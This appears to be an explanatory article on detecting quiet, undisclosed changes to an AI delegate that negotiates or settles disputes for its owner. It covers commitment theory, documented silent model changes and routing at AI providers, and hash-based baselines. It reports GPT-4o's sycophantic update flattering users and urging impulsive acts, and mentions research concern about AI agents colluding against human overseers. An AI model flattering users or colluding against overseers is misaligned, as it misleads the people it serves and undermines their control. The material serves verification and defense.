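# Detecting Undisclosed Changes to a Rival's AI Delegate

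## What an AI delegate is and why its owner might change it quietly

An AI delegate is an AI agent that makes decisions or negotiates on behalf of a person, company or state, called its principal. The counterpart is the party that deals with the delegate and relies on what the principal has announced about it. A seller might publish the rules its agent will follow when haggling over prices, and a government might announce that an AI system will respond to certain border incidents in a fixed way. Counterparts who believe such an announcement may sign contracts or make concessions that they would otherwise refuse.

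After announcing an agent, the principal can usually still alter it by training the model further, rewriting its instructions or replacing it with another model. The agent can keep the same name and web page throughout. Quiet retuning is any undisclosed change by the principal that alters how an announced delegate makes decisions. Operators of commercial AI services have already changed them without notice, though usually with no bargain at stake.

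Suppose a supplier announces an AI agent to settle disputes over delivery costs, such as who pays when a shipment arrives late or damaged, and promises that the agent will split the cost evenly. A buyer signs a long contract on that basis. About 20 disputes come up each week. The supplier runs the agent, and the buyer sees only its rulings and messages. Some months later, the supplier may retune the agent to split costs evenly less often. The buyer has to work out whether this has happened from evidence the supplier largely controls.

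### The parts a principal can change

Most current delegates are built around a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, changes the weights. The supplier could collect a few hundred transcripts in which the buyer ends up paying 70 percent and fine-tune the model on those. This might change the agent's rulings on costs but hardly affect its tone or its answers on other subjects. Swapping in a different model replaces all the weights and tends to change much more, including the wording and length of replies.

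The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation, is the easiest part to alter. In a minute, the supplier can add or delete a sentence telling the agent to treat claims without photographs as unproven. The change takes effect from the next conversation and leaves the model's weights untouched.

The harness is the software that connects the model to everything else. It supplies tools, which are programs the model can call, for example to look up a delivery record or issue a refund. If the lookup stops returning the carrier's admission of delay, the agent may rule differently on the same dispute, even though nobody has changed the model or its instructions. The harness also keeps memory, which is notes from earlier dealings that it adds to the model's input. A planted note that a buyer accepted a 70/30 split last spring without complaint could tilt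 later rulings toward the same split. Memory also grows in ordinary use, so a delegate's behavior can drift without anyone retuning it.

Some harnesses contain a router, which sends each request to one of several models according to difficulty, cost or customer. The supplier could use a router to send this buyer's disputes, or only the expensive ones, to another model while keeping the announced agent for everyone else. A principal that rents its model from an AI company may have no control over the weights, and the company could alter the model without the principal's knowledge. The counterpart would see much the same shift as after a retuning.

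The last part is the sampling settings, which govern how the software picks words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. The main setting is the temperature, T. If the scores are z, the probability of token i is

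p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. In a simplified ruling, the agent is about to name the buyer's share, and only "50" and "70" are possible. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, and the even split comes up 75 percent of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, and the even split comes up nearly 99 percent of the time. A single number in a settings file can therefore change how often the agent keeps the supplier's promise. Because the choice is random, an unchanged agent may also occasionally produce a lopsided ruling.

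### What the counterpart can see

The log probability of a token, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. A probability of 0.9 gives a logprob of about −0.105, and 0.75 gives about −0.288. A counterpart that sees logprobs can detect a change in the delegate far more easily than one that sees only the finished text.

The buyer in the example sees only the agent's outputs, so it can run only black-box tests. Each dispute gives it one random draw. Five even splits in a row come up 59 percent of the time if the agent splits disputes evenly at a rate of 90 percent, and 24 percent of the time if that rate has fallen to 75 percent, so such a run is weak evidence either way. If the supplier's interface also returned logprobs, the buyer could ask the agent the same question in March and in June and measure the change in a single token's logprob, apart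 from small numerical noise. But the buyer would have to trust that the supplier's software reported the real values.

A buyer who had the weights could run the model on its own machines, compute the probability of any ruling in any dispute, and compare the file with an earlier copy byte by byte. But the weights don't include the system prompt, tools, memory or router. The buyer would also need a way to know that the supplier runs only these weights.

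Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalize degrees of access with a transparency map, τ. It takes the program one player submitted and returns the belief about it that the other player's program receives. τ can range from returning the exact program to returning the same belief whatever the program is, in which case the observer learns nothing. Black-box queries fall between these extremes. Under this definition, retuning a delegate from program A to program B is invisible to the counterpart when τ(A) = τ(B).

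### Why an announced delegate can bind its principal

Bargainers used agents to commit themselves to a position long before software could fill that role. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is the limit achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorized only $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and the agent can show the seller all this, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling's conditions are that the agent's instructions be difficult or impossible to change, and that the other side can see both the instructions and their inflexibility.

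*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, defines commitment similarly. An actor commits by binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. AI agents could serve as commitment devices because they can act under complicated conditions that are hard to cover in a written contract. However, the survey warns that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, and an owner who can retune a delegate can intervene.

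A delegate can also commit its principal to a conditional rule, which is often more useful than an unconditional one. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive. The spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual aggression. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's type, hiring a flexible lawyer is the best choice for both spouses, because anyone who does otherwise meets aggression.

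Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied the idea to software. Each player hands a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two copies of the program cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player submits a program with any other text, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium and proves that programs of this type can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to.

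Later work has brought the model closer to AI delegates. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the model could describe principals who write prompts for language models, with the prompts as the programs. They also point out that Tennenholtz's comparison is brittle, since two versions of the same cooperative program that differ in a trivial detail will defect against each other. Their alternative is a program that simulates its opponent and responds to what the opponent does, which works even when the opponent is a neural network that nobody can analyze. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write the programs and exchange code before play. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the strategies are in prose and a language model interprets them, much as the supplier's agent would interpret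 an instruction to split costs evenly. Duclaux and colleagues found in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that more transparency between programs raised the level of cooperation that players could sustain. They regard this as a danger because they worry about AI agents colluding against human overseers, but a buyer and a supplier who want a dependable contract would welcome it.

### Why the commitment needs an unchanged agent

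Tennenholtz's result depends on the computer running the same file that the programs compare. Suppose one player can submit the matching program for comparison and then run a program that always defects. The other player's program finds a match and cooperates, so it gets 0 and the cheater gets 5. The cheater would have gotten only 3 by being honest, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Simulation fails in the same way, because a counterpart that simulates a copy learns only how the copy behaves, and the program that runs may be different.

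Several authors make the assumption explicit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove their theorems for institutions that can fully see each other's true operating procedures. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list problems with commitment by source code, including code that the counterpart cannot fully inspect and code that someone can modify after inspection. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) adds that users need assurance about how a commitment keeps its integrity once it is in operation. A principal could also show a false copy from the start instead of modifying the delegate later. Even a cryptographic commitment, a short published value that ties its author to one file, does not prove which file is running.

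Drawing on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that delegates in general add nothing unless the step by which a principal commits its delegate is already credible. A delegate about as complex and opaque as its principal may be no easier to trust than the principal.

Schelling noticed the same weakness in human commitments. A buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he will never pay more than $16,000 for the house, and show the seller the bet. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, so the commitment holds only if the third party refuses. A principal with access to its delegate's settings is even less bound, since it can change them without anyone's consent.

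Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between principal and agent can work as a commitment when outsiders cannot observe it. He found that equilibrium outcomes are the same as without delegation, provided that everyone knows of a contract that solves the usual problems of motivating the agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. He also showed that this result may not hold when those conditions fail. Software draws no wage and does not mind working, so these exceptions probably do little to help a principal commit through an AI delegate. If the counterpart cannot observe the delegate's real instructions, it should expect roughly the behavior it would get from the principal.

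### Motives for a quiet change

One reason to change a delegate quietly is that its owner announced a tough one and now faces a rival who won't back down. Leskelä describes a standard case from the economics of delegation, in which a company appoints a manager whose only task is to keep it in its market, regardless of profit. A rival that believes this expects a long fight and has less reason to enter. If the rival enters anyway, fighting on may cost the company more than withdrawing, and its owners will want to give the manager new orders. An AI delegate that rejects every offer below a published threshold creates the same problem for its owner when a counterpart refuses to meet the threshold.

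The principal has good reason to lower the threshold in secret, because other counterparts will still believe the agent is tough and give way to it. Schelling observed that negotiators often stake their reputation on never conceding, and that this works only if both the initial offer and the final outcome become known. Secretly softening the agent lets the principal concede in one deal and stay tough in the rest. The counterpart in that one deal welcomes the softer agent, but it would have liked to know beforehand whether the principal could soften it, because if so, holding out was worth trying.

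The opposite motive is to announce a fair agent and then exploit those who rely on it. Schlegel and Sun connect failures of commitment to what economists call hold-up, in which a party invests in a relationship and others take advantage of the sunk cost in later bargaining. By the time the supplier retunes its agent, it knows that leaving would be expensive for the buyer, which may have dropped its other suppliers and rebuilt its ordering system around this one.

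*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) models a deal in which one side offers a contract, the other side acts on it, and the first side then either honors the contract or takes a default option that may now look better. How firmly the first side is bound is private information that it cannot prove. The paper's examples include debt, where investors put in their money before the borrower chooses whether to default. The title states the conclusion. For the delivery contract, this suggests that a supplier that has locked its agent but cannot prove it will get little credit for doing so. An honest supplier therefore also has reason to want a test that the buyer can trust.

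A supplier might also retune its agent in what it regards as self-defense. If an agent is committed to an inflexible cooperative policy, others can adapt to exploit it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a comic example from outside AI, the restaurant chain Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some have blamed for the chain's bankruptcy. A buyer that knows the agent halves every bill could start padding its claims. The supplier might then instruct the agent to be stricter without telling the buyer, to avoid reopening the contract.

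Even a small change can save the supplier an attractive sum. Let c be the average cost of a dispute, so the supplier pays c/2 under an even split. If the retuned agent makes the buyer pay the whole cost in one dispute out of ten, the supplier saves c/2 in two of the week's 20 disputes, or c a week and 52c a year. The other 18 rulings each week go as the supplier promised, and the agent can give a plausible reason for each of the two that do not.

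## Documented silent changes in commercial AI services

Most of the evidence about undisclosed changes to AI systems involves companies that sell access to language models. People use these models through apps such as ChatGPT, and businesses connect their own software to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Many API customers request a model by a dated identifier such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, expecting the provider not to change that version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues observe that customers have no practical way to check whether it has changed (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). These customers are in much the same position as the buyer in the delivery contract, who sees the agent's rulings and little else.

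### New models under an old name

In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on tasks such as solving math problems and writing code. Behavior differed greatly between the two dates, with substantially worse results on some tasks and better results on others.

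OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots in its API, so developers who asked for the March model got it. OpenAI kept each snapshot for only a few months, however. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading the model. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving or declining. The comparison shows how much an ordinary update can change a model's behavior, but it does not document a provider secretly swapping models.

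In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also objected to how the study measured decline. The math task asked whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check, so neither was good at the task. The coding test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the reply ran as a program exactly as written, and the June version had started to add text around its code.

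Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the model's behavior changed and that nothing in the study points to a loss of capability. That distinction matters less to a counterpart. If the supplier's agent settles unclear points in the buyer's favor in March and in the supplier's favor in June, the buyer pays more even though the agent has lost no ability. The study's test used only prime numbers, which made it a poor measure of mathematical skill, but it did detect a change in how the model guessed.

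In April 2025, OpenAI made an unannounced change to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the training for this version had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which probably favored agreeable answers.

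OpenAI's automated tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Complaints spread quickly, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a first statement on April 29 and a longer account on May 2.

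ChatGPT users encountered three configurations of GPT-4o under one name in about five days. OpenAI said it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. The app doesn't offer dated identifiers, so these could not have helped its users. API customers could choose a dated version of GPT-4o, and Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, when they tracked it from June to December 2025.

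After this episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, it announced an update meant to make a current model more reliable with facts and more focused in its answers. The model kept its name, so a user who missed the announcement would have seen no sign of the change in the menu.

### Altered prompts and harnesses

Three times in 2025, the version of Grok that xAI runs on the social network X went live with a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. The explanations came afterwards, in posts on X. If they are accurate, the employees' edits don't count as quiet retuning, because the principal did not make them. But a counterpart would still have faced an altered delegate and would have had to take the company's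 word for who altered it. A dated identifier would not reveal such a change, because it refers only to the model, and the operator can put any instructions in front of that model.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a better documented case. It is a harness that lets Claude models read and edit a programmer's files. In spring 2026, its users complained for weeks that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

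On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It did so because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. Anthropic disclosed the new default in a dialog box inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

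On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change intended to improve efficiency in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

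On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but during the investigation, one test in a wider set showed a 3 percent drop in performance. It removed the instruction on April 20 and published its account on April 23, 50 days after the first of the three changes.

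Anthropic had started looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use of the product or its tests. Many employees were using a test build instead of the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Each change also affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints together looked like a vague general decline. Although Anthropic could read all of its own code, it took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. A counterpart that started a fresh session for every test would never have triggered that bug.

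The API was unaffected throughout, so someone sending test questions to the same Claude model through it, under any model identifier, would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

### Faults in the servers

Server problems can also change a model's behavior, even when its weights and instructions stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the longest-running bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming configuration. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

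Those percentages understate how many people were affected. About 30 percent of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers and others had none.

On August 25, a faulty configuration caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions and to make obvious syntax errors in code. That week, Anthropic also deployed new code for selecting tokens, which exposed a fault in the compiler for its chips. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, which had an effect similar to changing the sampling settings.

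Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. Its standard tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 9, five weeks after the bug began, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that Anthropic's status page now reported a bug affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Anthropic published the 16 percent figure in its full postmortem on September 17.

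*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bugs went undetected for weeks although they affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at peak. This wording could mislead, because the peak came near the end. The routing error affected roughly one request in 125 for more than three weeks, and Anthropic deployed a fix within a week of the sharp rise. If the buyer had sent 20 requests to Sonnet 4 in early August, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, there was about an 85 percent chance that none would have been affected. At the 16 percent rate, that chance would have been only about 3 percent. A change is similarly hard to detect when a principal retunes its agent for only a few disputes.

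Requesting a dated model identifier would not have helped, because customers got the model they asked for on servers that ran it badly. The platform they used mattered more. The routing error never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and it affected fewer than 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

### Requests that another model answered

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, the date of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. One week later, a paying subscriber noticed that it had become slower during the day and felt different to work with. The subscriber turned on the program's logs, found that gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 had answered instead, and posted the log line on the discussion site Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

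OpenAI deliberately rerouted this traffic. It explains in *Cyber Safety* that it considered GPT-5.3-Codex capable enough at hacking to need extra safeguards, so automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers could flag legitimate work by mistake. Users could apply to get the newer model back by verifying their identity, though one Hacker News commenter reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification. When OpenAI disclosed the policy on this page, only an early test version of its command-line program told users that a different model was answering. Notices elsewhere were due within days.

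The dated identifier in the log exposed the substitution but did not prevent it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a stricter rule for the API, under which OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for suspicious traffic and return an error instead of an answer. A customer who receives an error won't mistake it for a reply from the announced model.

In August 2026, users on the same forum made a similar complaint in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026). They had selected versions of GPT-5.6 but reported that a much smaller model, GPT-5.5 mini, was answering, based on metadata that the ChatGPT website receives with each reply. One user's metadata listed gpt-5-6-pro as the selected model and gpt-5-5-mini as the one the system had settled on, while the screen still showed GPT-5.6 Pro. Another user, who started the thread *Possible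 GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), saw no notice of a fallback and found that routing had returned to normal on the afternoon of August 26.

OpenAI reportedly attributed some of the downgrades to a fault, since fixed, that had sent about 3 percent of turns with its stronger models to GPT-5.5 mini. In the downgrade thread, OpenAI also gave another reason, saying it may temporarily limit access to some models because of "account activity", even for paying subscribers. It would not describe the checks behind this, and it closed the thread. The users' evidence is also incomplete because the metadata comes from OpenAI's own software, and one user asked OpenAI to confirm whether GPT-5.5 mini had really processed the requests.

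In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a translator reported that the tone of the replies changed from one day to the next. The translator's data export listed GPT-5.4 as the model behind every message. More than a week after the support team passed the case to specialists, the translator still had no explanation. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this case. In all of these episodes, users became suspicious because the replies were faster, slower or different in style, and then looked for a record that named the model. A principal that ran its own delegate could leave out such a record.

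xAI provides the clearest example of a dated identifier that stopped meaning what it had meant. On May 15, 2026, it retired a group of older Grok models, including grok-4-0709. xAI's *Migration Guides* confirm that requests under the old names still go through, but that newer models answer them. A request for grok-4-0709 now goes to grok-4.3 on its low reasoning setting, at grok-4.3's price. xAI presents this as a convenience, because customers do not have to change their code to keep it running. For the same reason, a customer who never reads the guide gets no error message to signal that a different model has taken over, and may first notice the change on a bill. One of the replacements, an image model, is itself due for retirement by xAI on November 2, 2026.

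The retirement was public, but the notice could be short. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026), dated May 8, gave users of its coding assistant one week to move off one of the Grok models. GitHub said it had brought its date forward because of the provider's decision. Oracle also sells access to Grok. According to its *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, customers could use the model until August 15 and would then lose access. Losing access is the safer outcome for someone relying on a delegate, because it forces them to find out what has happened.

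### A survey of 189 endpoints

Complaints reveal only the changes that people notice. Hardly anyone monitors these services systematically, partly because of the cost. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Their own survey was much cheaper to run. For over four months in 2025, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints across ten providers, counting each model offered by each provider as one endpoint. Each request was the single letter "x", and the researchers compared the logprobs of the reply's first token from one day to the next. They flagged a change only if the shift was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

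The survey found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. It monitored endpoints for different lengths of time, 42.8 years in total, which gives an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 58 percent chance of changing at least once in a year. The rate varied widely by provider, with 2.2 a year at Fireworks and 0.4 at xAI. The survey found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate there would have been about six, so OpenAI probably kept these models steadier, at least against shifts large enough for the survey to flag.

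Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models may be less stable than customers expect because, although the published file is fixed, the company hosting the model chooses the software, chips and numerical precision, and could load a different file. Some of the suspected changes affected models with dated names. At Fireworks, deepseek-chat-v3-0324, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, apparently changed three times between June and December. At another host, Crusoe, the most probable first token of deepseek-r1-0528 changed.

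The researchers call these changes suspected because they had no independent record of what the providers had done. In June and July 2025 they asked some of the companies about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a particular change. Some of the 37 changes may be trivial. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that divides text into tokens. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the survey may have counted them twice.

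The survey could easily have missed changes, however. It examined only one token of the reply to one meaningless prompt, so it would probably not have caught a router that diverted only certain customers or topics. It also needed endpoints that return logprobs, and only 23 percent of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, do so. One-token tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter became impossible on September 24, 2025, when OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for those requests.

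### From providers to principals

A counterpart should expect an announced delegate to change at some point even if its principal is honest. The survey's rate comes from AI providers, so it applies most directly to a principal that rents its model from one. If the supplier's agent ran on an open-weight model at a busy hosting company, the buyer might see a real shift in the agent's rulings within a year without any action by the supplier.

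The evidence for deliberate cheating is much thinner. Answers that broke into Thai benefited nobody, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want a forgetful coding agent. Other changes did serve the companies' interests, such as steering old customers to a new model at a new price or restricting accounts for reasons the company would not explain. Still, the people affected were customers, and none of these companies was using a promise about how its system would decide to bargain against them. The accounts of motive also come mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and outsiders have little means of checking this.

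These cases also came to light under conditions that a counterpart will rarely have. Thousands of people used the same service, compared notes in public and could embarrass a company that depended on their subscriptions. The buyer has 20 disputes a week and nobody to compare them with. The changes that became public tended to have obvious symptoms, because nobody was trying to hide them. A supplier who wanted to cheat could keep the agent's speed and style the same, alter only a few rulings and make sure that no log named another model. If a company has already done this successfully, nobody would have posted about it, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how often it happens.

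## Recording what was announced

To show that the supplier's agent has changed, the buyer in the delivery contract needs a record of what the agent was at the start, called the baseline. The baseline has to cover every part of the agent that the supplier can alter, because a supplier that wants to cheat will change a part that nobody recorded.

### What goes into a baseline

One entry identifies the model's weights. A supplier that runs the model itself can give a hash of the weight file, a short value computed from the file's contents. A supplier that rents the model doesn't have the file, so it can only name the provider and the exact model identifier it requests. Another entry holds the full system prompt, including any text the harness adds during a dispute, such as the buyer's payment history.

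The tool list should state what each tool does and what data it returns. The baseline should include the sampling settings and harness options even when the supplier leaves them at their defaults, because a provider can change a default. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI did this on October 30, 2026, in its Agents API, which runs the harness for customers. The service condenses long conversations to fit the model's input, and from that date it did so in the background by default. The same update let developers replace an agent's tools mid-session, so an agent could finish a dispute with different tools from those it started with.

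The memory policy covers which notes the agent keeps between disputes, who can edit them and when the harness deletes them. The harness entry gives the software version and the rules of any router. The last two entries are a rule for permitted changes and a stored sample of the agent's outputs. For each sampled output, the buyer keeps the exact question, the full reply, the time and any logprobs. The sample is the only entry that the buyer can later check without the supplier's help.

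### Committing to a file without showing it

The supplier may have good reasons to keep its system prompt private. The prompt might describe its fraud checks, for example. It can still bind itself to the text by publishing a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The commitment takes five steps:

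1. The supplier saves the system prompt as a file, m.
2. It generates a random string of 256 bits, r, called the salt.
3. It joins the two and computes c = SHA-256(r ‖ m).
4. It sends c to the buyer, who stores it with the date.
5. If a dispute arises later, the supplier hands over r and m. The buyer or an arbitrator repeats the calculation and compares the result with c.

If the values match, the supplier had settled on that text by the time it sent c.

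The salt protects short or predictable files. Suppose the buyer can guess the whole prompt except for a whole-dollar limit of up to $1 million. Without a salt, the buyer could hash all million versions on an ordinary computer in about a second and see which one matches c. With the salt, the buyer would also have to guess r, which has more than 10^77 possible values. The parties should fix the salt's length in advance. Otherwise, the supplier could later claim that the prompt's first sentence was the end of the salt and reveal a shortened prompt that still matches.

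A weight file is far too long to guess from its hash, but an unsalted hash can reveal which public model it came from. For an open-weight model, leaving out the salt may suit both sides, since the buyer can download the published file and compute the hash itself. But the hash depends on the exact bytes, so saving the same weights in another format changes it. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, avoids this by hashing the model in a standard format that always writes equal numbers the same way.

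The supplier can cover all eight entries of the baseline with one published value by using a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. It first computes a salted hash for each entry, c1 to c8. It then hashes them in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one value is left:

h12 = H(c1 ‖ c2), h34 = H(c3 ‖ c4), h56 = H(c5 ‖ c6), h78 = H(c7 ‖ c8)

h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)

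root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If entry 3 is the tool list, the supplier can reveal it alone by handing over the list, its salt and the hashes c4, h12 and h5678. The buyer computes c3 from the list and its salt, combines it with c4 to get h34, and then uses h12 and h5678 to compute the root. If the result equals the published root, the tool list is the one the supplier committed to. The other seven entries stay private. With 1,024 entries, the buyer would need only ten hashes, so the supplier can commit to every output in a large sample separately.

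Each entry needs its own salt, because revealing one entry also reveals the hash of its neighbor. If entry 4 holds the sampling settings, which have few plausible values, the buyer could work out an unsalted entry by trying each one. The parties also have to agree on which position holds which file. Otherwise, the supplier could commit to two system prompts and later reveal whichever one suited it. Printing the root in the signed contract stops the supplier from showing different roots to different people.

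### What a pinned version promises

When the supplier rents its model, the baseline can contain only an identifier, which is only as reliable as the provider's promise about it. Version pinning means requesting a model by an identifier that the provider promises not to change. Anthropic makes one of the firmest such promises among the large developers. Its *Model IDs and versioning* rules out any update to the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and Anthropic releases updated versions under new ones.

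It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. Until its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each fixed identifier, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, which Anthropic can point at a newer model. It has typically moved its aliases within a week of a release. From the 4.6 generation on, fixed identifiers have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 in a buyer's baseline is a fixed version, while claude-sonnet-4-5 could change.

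OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for its flagship model, describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". The only identifier it lists is gpt-6-astra, which has no date, whereas the older gpt-5 also came as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns developers to expect differences in behavior between snapshots, and recommends using pinned versions and testing them. OpenAI also offers chat-latest, which it moved to a newer model on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Its changelog calls chat-latest a snapshot too, so a contract that requires only "a snapshot" may not fix the model version.

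Google is more guarded and says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" names switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. According to a copy of Google's changelog published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026. Google would email the supplier, its customer, so the buyer would learn of the switch only if the supplier passed the notice on.

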